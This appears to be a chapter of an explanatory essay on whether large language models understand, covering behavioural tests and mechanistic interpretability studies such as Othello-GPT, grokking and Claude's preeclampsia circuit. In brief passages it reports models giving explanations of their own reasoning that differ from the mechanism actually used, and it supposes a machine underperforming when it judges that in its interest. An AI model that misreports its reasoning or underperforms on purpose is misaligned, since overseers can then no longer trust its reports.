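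They express this mathematically. Let f be a way of interpreting a concept, which sorts every statement or example x into right and wrong, and let f* be the correct interpretation. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every interpretation f that a person might have,

f(x) = f*(x) for all x in S implies f = f*

An LLM might interpret a concept in a way that no person would, and so answer every question in S correctly but still get the concept wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this Potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that were only façades. In one of their examples, GPT-4o correctly explained what an ABAB rhyme scheme is, wrote lines that didn't fit it, and then correctly said that they didn't rhyme.

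"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example and 40% of those that asked them to edit one. They were wrong a little over a quarter of the time when judging whether something was an example, which the paper reports as a failure rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means guessing.

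The researchers also asked models to write an example or a non-example of a concept, then to classify what they had written in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's answers were inconsistent about 32% of the time, compared with about 2% for two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. However, DeepSeek-R1 failed 52% of the editing tasks, so a model can give consistent answers and still misapply a concept.

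The study's main weakness is its comparison with people. Mancoridis and colleagues say that people who understood the concepts wouldn't make the same mistakes, but they support this with examples rather than human test scores. Some of the tasks seem hard. For example, models had to spot psychological biases in Reddit posts, and plenty of students who can define the sunk cost fallacy would miss it in such a post.

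The failure rates are also a poor guide to current models, since the study's models all date from early 2025 or before. *Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (2026), which covers newer models including GPT-5, argues that reasoning makes models more robust on tests of inferring what other people think. But the warning about definitions doesn't depend on the exact rates. Training text is full of definitions, so a model that describes a disease perfectly may still not use that description when it makes a diagnosis.

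### Good directions from a bad map

Keyon Vafa, who worked on the Potemkin study, has also tested whether networks that make accurate predictions have learned what underlies those predictions. Harvard's *Does AI understand?* describes how he and his colleagues trained a model on street directions around Manhattan. The model gave accurate routes 99% of the time. But when the researchers pieced together the map its routes implied, they found invented roads, jumps across Central Park and diagonal streets through the city's grid.

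This matters when conditions change. When the researchers closed 1% of the streets, the accuracy of one version fell from nearly 100% to about 67%. A driver with an accurate map of Manhattan would usually find another way round.

In 2025 Vafa and other colleagues ran a similar test with planets. They trained a network on simulated orbits until it could predict very accurately where a planet would go next. They then trained it a little further to report the force on the planet. Isaac Newton's law says that this force depends on the two masses and the distance between them:

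F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

The formula that best described the network's answers looked nothing like the single law that governs all the orbits, and it changed when the researchers used a different sample of solar systems. The network had apparently learned ways to continue an orbit without learning that law.

These networks were trained only on directions or orbits, so the results don't show that an LLM can't use a map or Newton's law. In a more favourable example, Vafa himself notes that LLMs give a sensible order when asked how to stack a marble, a beach ball, a stove pot and some grass, although they have presumably never seen the question. An incoherent map also doesn't prove a lack of understanding. Most people wrongly think that San Diego is west of Reno, but they still understand a good deal about where things are.

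In Vafa's test of the street network, the researchers found the flaw by comparing many of the model's answers with one another, without looking inside the model. Accurate answers to one kind of question are weak evidence of understanding, but a large and varied set of answers can reveal a lot about the system that produced them.

### When failure doesn't mean inability

A failed test may show that a system lacks an ability, or only that something stopped the system from using it. A pianist with a broken wrist plays badly but hasn't forgotten how to play. Block similarly says that an intelligent machine might not act intelligently if its programming made it believe that doing so was against its interests.

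Researchers at Apple started a dispute about this question with *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They gave reasoning models puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for N disks takes 2^N − 1 moves, and the models had to write out every move. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks, and some people took this as evidence that they couldn't really reason.

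*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) argued that the Apple study's disk puzzle measured how well models could write out a very long list of moves. It reported that several models had very high accuracy when asked instead for a short program to solve the puzzle with 15 disks, which takes 32,767 moves. Critics also noticed that some of the study's river-crossing puzzles had no solution, so a model could only fail them.

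The Apple researchers replied that the models hadn't run out of space. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came after about 40. But an early mistake is also what we would expect from a model that knows the method and occasionally slips. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, then

- it completes five disks (31 moves) with probability 0.99³¹ ≈ 73%
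- it completes eight disks (255 moves) with probability 0.99²⁵⁵ ≈ 8%
- its first mistake comes, on average, at about the hundredth move.

Scores would therefore collapse as the puzzle grew, even though the model's grasp of the method stayed the same. Most people would also make mistakes if they had to write out 255 moves without touching any disks. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues more generally that it seems odd to set models problems that most people couldn't reason through flawlessly.

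The program is not decisive evidence for the other side, because the Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses and a model could have remembered the solution. The comment also describes its test as preliminary. A better experiment would change a rule, such as forbidding moves between two of the pegs, and let the model write a program. If it solved the new puzzle, its trouble with long lists would look like a mistake in carrying out the method. Writing the textbook program anyway would suggest that it had never understood why the method works.

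### Two ways of judging machines by human standards

The philosophers Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf describe two kinds of anthropocentric bias, the tendency to judge machines unfairly by human standards. One is to assume that a model that fails a test must lack the ability the test is meant to measure. The other is to dismiss a success because the model did the task differently from a person.

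People who make the first mistake overlook other reasons for failure. A task may require more than the ability being tested, as when a researcher asks a model whether a sentence is grammatical instead of checking which of two sentences it assigns a higher probability. The model may not have room to write out enough steps, or some other process inside it may interfere. Tests can also treat people and models differently. In 2022 Andrew Lampinen looked at a study in which people had seemed better than LLMs at following deeply nested sentences. Only the people had received instructions and practice. When he gave the models a few examples first, they did at least as well as the people.

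The second mistake is like marking a pupil's multiplication wrong because she used a method from another country. A method can be unfamiliar and still work for every pair of numbers. Memorising the answers to that day's test would be a real fault, because it wouldn't help her with other sums. Trott describes a more extreme attitude, which he calls "axiomatic rejection". Someone who is certain from the start that LLMs can't understand language must conclude that any test an LLM passes is a bad test, so no result could change that person's mind.

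Mancoridis and colleagues are partly open to the same criticism. They are right that an exam designed for people may not suit an LLM. But a pattern of mistakes that no person would make isn't in itself evidence that the LLM understands nothing. The models they tested produced correct examples 60% of the time after defining a concept, which suggests a partial and unreliable grasp rather than none.

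It is just as easy to err in a model's favour by assuming, as ELIZA's users did, that a fluent answer has the same cause in a model as it would in a person. The remedy for both this error and these biases is to identify other explanations for a result and find a test that would distinguish between them.

### What behaviour is good evidence?

Four kinds of behaviour are hard to produce without understanding, especially in combination. One is giving answers that are robust to variation. If a doctor testing a model changes the patient's name or the order of the symptoms, the model's diagnosis should stay the same. If she adds a blood test that rules the disease out, the diagnosis should change. She needs to check both, because a model that ignored the case and always named the same disease would pass the first check.

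A model should also be able to use what it knows across different tasks. Someone who understands a disease can recognise it, predict its course, say which finding would count against the diagnosis and correct a bad description of the disease. Suppose a shortcut has a 30% chance of working on any one of these tasks. If the tasks were unrelated, it would work on all four with probability 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. Real tasks overlap, so the figure would be higher, but each new kind of task still makes it less likely that a shortcut would work on all of them.

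Successful intervention means choosing an action that has the intended effect. A mechanic who says the thermostat is stuck can replace it and see whether the engine stays cool. This evidence is harder to fake than an essay because the engine's response doesn't depend on how well the mechanic writes. But people can succeed for the wrong reasons, as doctors did when they prevented malaria by draining swamps to get rid of bad air.

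A correct explanation is the easiest of the four to copy from training text, and it may have little to do with what the model does. Chacón Sartori (2026), in *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, had LLMs choose settings for compilers, which turn code into machine instructions, and for training neural networks. In the task where the models could observe little of what caused the results, their actions worked 31 percentage points more often than their explanations were right. The gap reversed in the task where they could observe more, with explanations ahead by 30 points. With only two tasks, we can't tell how general this pattern is. Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues found a related gap when GPT-5 judged who had written an answer. Its stated reasons only partly matched the features that predicted its judgements.

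Chacón Sartori concludes that a system's explanation should also be the basis of its action. The doctor could test this through behaviour too, by asking the model to explain its diagnosis and then describing a second patient for whom that explanation implies a different treatment. If the model recommends the first treatment again, its advice was probably not based on its explanation.

An AI system that did well on all of this, over many new cases, would meet the standard we normally use to judge whether a person understands something. On an ability-based account, that would nearly settle the question. On a model-based account, it would be strong evidence but not proof, because a large enough collection of shortcuts could still pass any particular set of tests. More varied tests would require a larger collection, which should be easier to distinguish from a compact model of the disease by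 looking inside the network.

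## What do the inner workings of language models show about understanding?

Developers can record every number inside an LLM, but they can't tell from the numbers alone whether a diagnosis came from a large collection of shortcuts or from a compact model of the disease. Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to find out by working backwards from a trained network to the procedures it uses. In one respect their work is easier than a neuroscientist's, because they can change any number in the network and rerun it on the same text.

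### Finding features

A feature is a direction in the space of a model's token vectors that stands for a property or thing. To measure how active a feature is, researchers multiply each number in a token's vector, x, by the matching number in the feature's direction, w, and add up the results to get w · x. A high total means the vector points strongly in the feature's direction.

In 2024 Adly Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes how the team checked what the feature stood for. It became active when texts in several languages named or described the bridge, and when the model received a picture of it. It reached its highest values only for that bridge, so it wasn't a feature for bridges or landmarks in general.

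Such features are hard to find because a model has far more features than neurons. It represents them as directions that are nearly at right angles, which works because only a few features matter in any one text. As a result, a single neuron responds to many unrelated things. To separate the features, researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to reconstruct the model's vectors from a much larger set of units, with a penalty for using many units at once. Each unit then tends to stand for one thing. The method isn't fully reliable, since it sometimes splits one feature into several or picks out a chance pattern.

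### Testing whether a feature does anything

A feature can track something without affecting the model's output. A car's speedometer tracks its speed, but moving the needle by hand won't make the car go faster. Researchers therefore change a feature's activity and watch what the model does. When Anthropic's researchers fixed the bridge feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude brought almost every conversation back to the bridge. It even said it was the Golden Gate Bridge when asked about its physical form.

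Making a large change to a feature can show that it affects the output, but may not reveal what the feature does at ordinary levels. Removing a part to see what fails can also mislead, as it did when Jonas and Kording found transistors in a microprocessor that seemed necessary only for the game Donkey Kong. In the most convincing experiments, researchers make a specific change and correctly predict the model's new answer.

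### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz treat understanding as a grasp of connections and sort the findings into three tiers. In the first, conceptual understanding, a feature connects different descriptions of the same thing, as the bridge feature does.

The second tier, called state-of-the-world understanding, depends on connections between features. When the "Michael Jordan" feature is active, the model's weights can activate the "basketball" feature too, so the model has in effect stored a fact. The model may also track facts that change, such as the position in a game.

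The third is principled understanding, in which a compact procedure replaces many separate facts. A circuit, which is a set of model components working together, carries out the procedure. One simple circuit completes repeated names. If "Michael Jordan" appears in a text and "Michael" appears again later, the circuit predicts "Jordan" as the next word.

1. When the model first processes "Jordan", one attention head marks it as the token that came after "Michael".
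2. At the second "Michael", an attention head in a later layer looks for a token with that mark, finds "Jordan" and makes it more probable as the next token.

This works for any pair of tokens, even random ones. Beckmann and Queloz don't count it as principled understanding, because it copies text without connecting any facts, but it shows that a network can learn a general procedure.

### Inside a diagnosis

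In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a medical case. The patient was 32 years old and 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The researchers asked Claude to name one other symptom to check for. Its most likely answer was visual disturbances, and its second most likely was protein in the urine.

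Both are good answers because they are further signs of preeclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that the prompt never named. Claude could have produced them because they often appear alongside the prompt's symptoms in medical writing, or it could have worked out the disease first. To find out, the researchers built an attribution graph, a diagram of which features activated which others between the prompt and the answer. The symptoms activated features for preeclampsia, and these activated features for its other signs. The graph also contained features for a rival diagnosis, a disorder of the bile ducts or gallbladder.

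When the researchers then suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude's leading answer changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the rival diagnosis. So the original answer depended on a representation of the disease, and on connections that match real medical ones.

This is close to what the doctor with the puzzling patient wanted to know, but it covers only one prompt about a well-known disease. The graph is also an approximation, built from a simplified copy of the model, and it leaves part of the computation unexplained. It gives her some reason to trust similar answers about preeclampsia, but very little reason to trust an answer about a disease described in only a few case reports.

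### A game board that nobody showed the network

Kenneth Li and colleagues trained Othello-GPT, a small language model, on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the board or the rules. In Othello, a player places a disc to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so one move can alter many squares. Almost all the moves the network produced were legal, even in games that began with an opening the researchers had left out of its training. About a quarter of all possible games begin with that opening.

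The researchers wanted to know whether the network kept track of the board. They trained probes, small separate programs that try to read the state of each square from the network's vectors. A simple probe calculates

score = w · x + b

and reports that a feature is present if the score is above zero, where b is an adjustable constant. Simple probes did badly at telling black discs from white ones. More complicated probes made as few as 1.7% errors, but a sceptic could object that a complicated probe might be working out the board for itself. Neel Nanda and others then found that simple probes were almost perfect if they looked for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white". The network had recorded the board from the point of view of whoever was about to move.

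Both teams also altered discs on the board recorded inside the network, and the network then proposed moves that were legal on the altered board but illegal in the actual game. This is strong evidence that the network has a world model, an internal representation of the board that it uses to choose its moves.

In 2024 Adam Karvonen and colleagues studied how the network works out the state of the board and found many separate rules that each cover a small part of it. One rule, for example, updates certain squares only if someone has just played A4 and particular neighbouring squares are full. Their best guess was that the network uses a "bag of heuristics" rather than a single short procedure, though they couldn't rule one out. Some neurons track how far the game has gone and make the network more likely to predict moves that are common at that stage. Near the end of a game, the network seems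 to rely less on its internal representation of the board.

The experimental results stand despite this objection, because the network still uses its internal representation of the board, even if it builds it from hundreds of small rules. But those small rules are less compact than the rules of Othello, which fit on a card. If understanding requires bringing many facts under a few principles, the network understands the game poorly. A network that relies on local rules may also fail in positions that the rules don't cover.

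### Turning circles to add numbers

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the best example of a network moving from memorised facts to a principle, in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small network on addition modulo 113, which works like a clock with 113 hours. For example, 55 + 71 is 126, which goes once round the clock and ends at 13. There are 12,769 such sums, and the network trained on 30% of them.

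It soon got all of its training sums right and did badly on the rest, as one would expect if it had memorised them. After about 10,000 passes through the same sums, its accuracy on the others rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call such a delayed jump "grokking". By studying the weights, Nanda and colleagues worked out the procedure that the network had learned:

1. It turns each number into an angle. On a circle where 113 steps make one full turn, 55 is about 175° and 71 is about 226°.
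2. It adds the angles by multiplying and adding their sines and cosines, using school formulas such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The total of 401° is the same direction as 41°, which is the angle for 13, so the clock resets by itself.
3. It gives every possible answer c a score that is highest when c's angle matches the total.

One circle isn't enough, because 12 and 14 have almost the same angle as 13 and would score about 0.998 against 13's perfect 1. The network therefore uses five circles, on which each step turns the angle by a different amount. If all five count equally, the score is

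score(c) = Σ cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113), summed over k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52

where k is the number of full turns that 113 steps make. For 55 + 71, three of the possible answers score as follows.

| Answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 14 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| 21 | 0.998 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |

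On the first circle, 21 looks almost as good as 13, but the others rule it out.

To check this account, the researchers removed the five frequencies from the network's calculations, and its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies instead, the network did slightly better than before. They also tracked both methods during training. The circles developed gradually while the network still relied on memorised sums, and test accuracy rose sharply only later, as the network lost what it had memorised. It lost the memorised sums because training penalised large weights, and storing thousands of separate answers incurs a large penalty. Without such a penalty, the sharp rise in test accuracy never happened.

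The redescription fallacy is easy to see here. The developers trained the network only to predict answers, yet it learned a method that works for every pair of numbers. But the network can add with only this one modulus, so it could not compute a sum modulo 114. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes that changing the training settings can make a network learn a different circuit for the same task.

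### Six months after August

A network trained on only one kind of sum might have to find a neat method. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) looked for a similarly neat method in Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary LLM from Meta. They asked it questions such as, "What month is six months after August?" Llama represents the months as points around a circle, so the obvious guess was that it would move six places round that circle.

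To work out which month comes six months after August, one language model treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums.

The researchers showed this by copying part of Llama's internal state from one question into another. When they copied the state from "6+8=" into a question about months, Llama tended to answer "February". When they copied from the months question into an unrelated sum, it tended to answer 14, or sometimes 114, and never a month. Llama got some months questions wrong, such as the one about twenty months after October. Even then, copying its state into a sum produced the right total 63% of the time, so it had often done the addition correctly and then failed to turn the result into a month.

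In the layer where this happens, 28 neurons, or 0.2% of the layer, do most of the computation. Like the small network, these neurons use circles, but theirs repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, which suits decimal numbers. A total of 14 has the same position on the circle of 5 as 4, 9 or 19, and the larger circles distinguish between them. Two of the neurons track whether the total is odd or even, and when only those two were switched off, the model became more likely to give a neighbouring number.

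Llama relies mostly, but not entirely, on these 28 neurons to do plain sums. Switching them all off cut its accuracy from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the other neurons in that part of the layer instead cut it only to 86%, and most of the new mistakes were in sums where both numbers were large.

Feucht and colleagues studied only one model and only questions about counting forwards, and they didn't work out how it turns 14 into February. Still, the result is good evidence of a general procedure in a model that nobody trained specially for arithmetic. It is also a reason to be careful with the word "heuristic", because the neurons add numbers together even though each one follows a crude rule, such as becoming active when one number is even and the other is odd.

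### Many mechanisms at once

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann collect evidence that a model usually has many mechanisms for each task, not just one as these examples suggest, and that these mechanisms vary widely in quality and can help, replace or overrule one another. Queloz and Beckmann compare an LLM to a jury that meets for several days with new jurors every morning. Each group reads the notes left on the table, adds its own and leaves, and the last group has to give one verdict.

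When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, one pathway estimates that the total is near 92, and another uses only the last digits to determine that it must end in 5. Together they give 95. When someone asks Claude how it got the answer, it describes the method taught in schools, adding the ones and carrying, which is a correct method but not the one it used.

Different mechanisms in a model can also do the same job. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes a search in GPT-2 for a circuit, a small set of connections that could do a task by itself. The researchers repeated the search twenty times, discouraging it from reusing connections, and found several circuits with little overlap. In other experiments on GPT-2, researchers suppressed an attention head that copies a name into the answer, and heads in later layers did the copying instead. So a part can contribute to the model's answer even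 if removing it doesn't change that answer.

A bad answer is usually weaker evidence against understanding in a language model than in a person, because the model may contain a good mechanism that didn't determine the answer. Researchers have found a circuit in language models that correctly judges whether an argument is valid from its form. The models are still less likely to accept a valid argument about apples being "vegetations" and "institutions" than one about apples being fruit, because other mechanisms respond to how plausible the statements are. In a test of matching brackets, strengthening the reliable mechanisms raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100%.

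The network that gave directions around Manhattan may be another such case, even though its routes implied a map full of invented streets. In a forthcoming paper with André Freitas, Beckmann and Queloz report finding an accurate map inside the network. On long trips and forced detours, the network loses track of where it is on that map and suggests impossible turns. A faulty map could produce equally bad directions, but here a developer would need to fix how the network tracks its position.

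Good answers can also be misleading evidence of understanding. GPT-2 learned to sort film reviews accurately into positive and negative, but it relied partly on the names of actors who tended to appear in positive or negative reviews. When researchers replaced a name with that of an actor with the opposite record, GPT-2 often changed its classification.

### A standard for AI understanding

Queloz and Beckmann use these findings to define what it is for a model to understand. They call a set of features, connections and circuits "sound" if it matches the parts of a subject that matter for the task, if the match is no accident, and if the model's calculations make use of it. A model understands what it is doing in a particular case if sound circuitry produces the answer. That requires four things:

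- The model contains such circuitry.
- The case activates it.
- The model applies it to the case correctly, which the Manhattan network failed to do on detours.
- It controls the answer, and no worse mechanism overrules it.

The circuitry can vary from case to case and include shortcuts, provided the combination is reliable. A model understands a whole subject to the extent that this happens across a stated range of cases. Queloz and Beckmann also distinguish how deep a model's understanding is from how consistently the model uses it. A model that always uses a shallow understanding might be as unreliable as one that often fails to use a deep understanding. The first needs better training on the subject, while the second may only need more room to write out its reasoning.

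Their standard improves on asking whether a model understands in general, because researchers can test each part of it. It is less clear how many shortcuts a model can combine before the result stops being understanding, because soundness is a matter of degree. The standard draws no sharp line between Claude's two-part method for sums and a vast collection of rules that happens to work. It also would not satisfy Searle, who could say that circuitry matching the structure of a disease still isn't about the disease.

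The larger problem is applying this approach to the best models. The circuits that researchers understand well come from small networks, GPT-2, an 8-billion-weight Llama and a small Claude model from 2024. Krakauer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers, who found "massive complexity" behind a model's answers even in simple contexts. None of these studies explains how Claude found its counterexample to the invariant subspace problem.

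Queloz and Beckmann reply that researchers can learn how a model handles one kind of task without taking the whole model apart. They also cite research suggesting that larger networks tend to find more general solutions than small ones, so a larger network does not necessarily memorise more. Developers have begun to include evidence from inside their models in the reports they publish with new releases. These points are fair, but findings in small models only show what this kind of network can learn. They don't show what GPT-6 Astra did in a particular patient's case. For now, a doctor who consults one of the best models has to rely mainly on its behaviour in new and varied cases, which Queloz and Beckmann accept is a weaker substitute for evidence from inside the model.

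### Is a world model enough?

In *Beyond World Models*, Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue that having a world model doesn't amount to understanding, though they don't deny that AI could understand things. They use "world model" to mean a representation that tracks objects, their states and the rules by which those states change. They give three examples to support their argument.

Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer made of dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. Someone enters 641 by setting up 641 dominoes, and one domino further along never falls. A model that tracks every domino would show that it stayed up because its neighbours did. But what explains the whole pattern is that 641 is prime, a fact that no domino's position contains.

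In the second example, Henri Poincaré observed that most mathematicians want to know why the steps of a proof come in the order they do, as well as whether each step is correct. A proof checker shows the difference, since it can approve millions of steps without understanding where they lead. In the third example, a student can picture electrons jumping between orbits in Niels Bohr's model of the atom. According to Karl Popper, she won't understand the model as a theory unless she knows that Bohr was trying to explain why atoms give off light only at certain sharp frequencies.

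Gupta and Pruthi reject the obvious reply that a world model could include "641 is prime" as one of its states. They argue that if anything can count as a state, no failure of understanding could be evidence against the theory, and the states would provide the whole explanation.

Their answer is a good objection to a theory that adds states whenever it needs them. It is weaker against claims about a particular network, because researchers can test those claims. They can look for a feature that represents primeness, suppress it and see what happens, as they did with preeclampsia. If they found nothing, the claim would be wrong. The examples still show that tracking a board is a modest achievement. Othello-GPT represents where the discs are, but the experiments give no evidence that it represents why a move is good.

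### Using a map and making one

A system with a rich and useful representation of one environment may not build a new one for a different environment. Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, imagines two systems with the same map of six places and the same method of finding routes. They give identical answers to every question about connections and shortest paths, including questions nobody had thought of before. Both then receive reports of which of the 15 possible connections exist in a different environment with the same six places. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps using the old map.

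No test on the first map could have told the two apart. Wu concludes that a system's ability to use one representation doesn't show that it could acquire another. Even a system that can learn a new rule might need someone to state it because it can't work the rule out from examples. It might learn from examples but be unable to choose useful ones for itself, or learn a rule and lose it when the conversation ends.

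The experiments show that Othello-GPT uses an internal representation of the board and that Nanda and colleagues' network can add pairs of numbers that weren't in its training data. They don't show that either network could learn a new game or a new kind of sum. The training program produced these abilities by changing the networks' weights, but it isn't part of the finished networks. Beckmann and Queloz make a similar distinction between "crystallized" understanding, which a model gained in training, and "fluid" understanding, which it would need to grasp a new principle on the spot.

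In 2025, ARC-AGI offered evidence that LLMs usually struggled to work out new rules. GPT-6 Astra has since worked out the rules of unfamiliar games efficiently, which is good evidence that it can discover rules as well as apply them. Wu would credit everything that took part in the test, because Astra's score depended heavily on the software that managed its memory, and the model didn't work out the rules entirely by itself. The evidence is also behavioural, and these studies haven't identified a circuit for working out new rules comparable to the 28 neurons Llama uses for sums.

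### Did the networks copy the brain?

Nobody designed these mechanisms to resemble a brain's, and some of them are unlike anything people knowingly do. We don't add by turning five circles at once, and we don't usually reach 95 by combining a rough guess with a last digit. If understanding addition means having the right internal model of it, these circuits plausibly qualify, and a machine could understand at least some things without copying human steps. Someone who thinks understanding requires consciousness, or a body with something at stake, will say that circuits alone can't amount to understanding.

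Like LLMs, brains are messy. A brain can perform the same function with different structures, so one structure can take over when another fails. Neuroscientists call this "degeneracy". Queloz and Beckmann think the main difference between people and LLMs is that people are better at coordinating their partial knowledge, often with help from pen and paper or from other people. An LLM that can write out intermediate steps may be doing something similar.

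When Feucht and colleagues left Llama with just the 28 neurons in that part of one layer, it still got most sums right, and a researcher who tested it only on small numbers might have thought nothing was missing. A brain simulation that kept only the important parts could pass its first tests in the same way while lacking the mechanisms that the original falls back on in harder cases.
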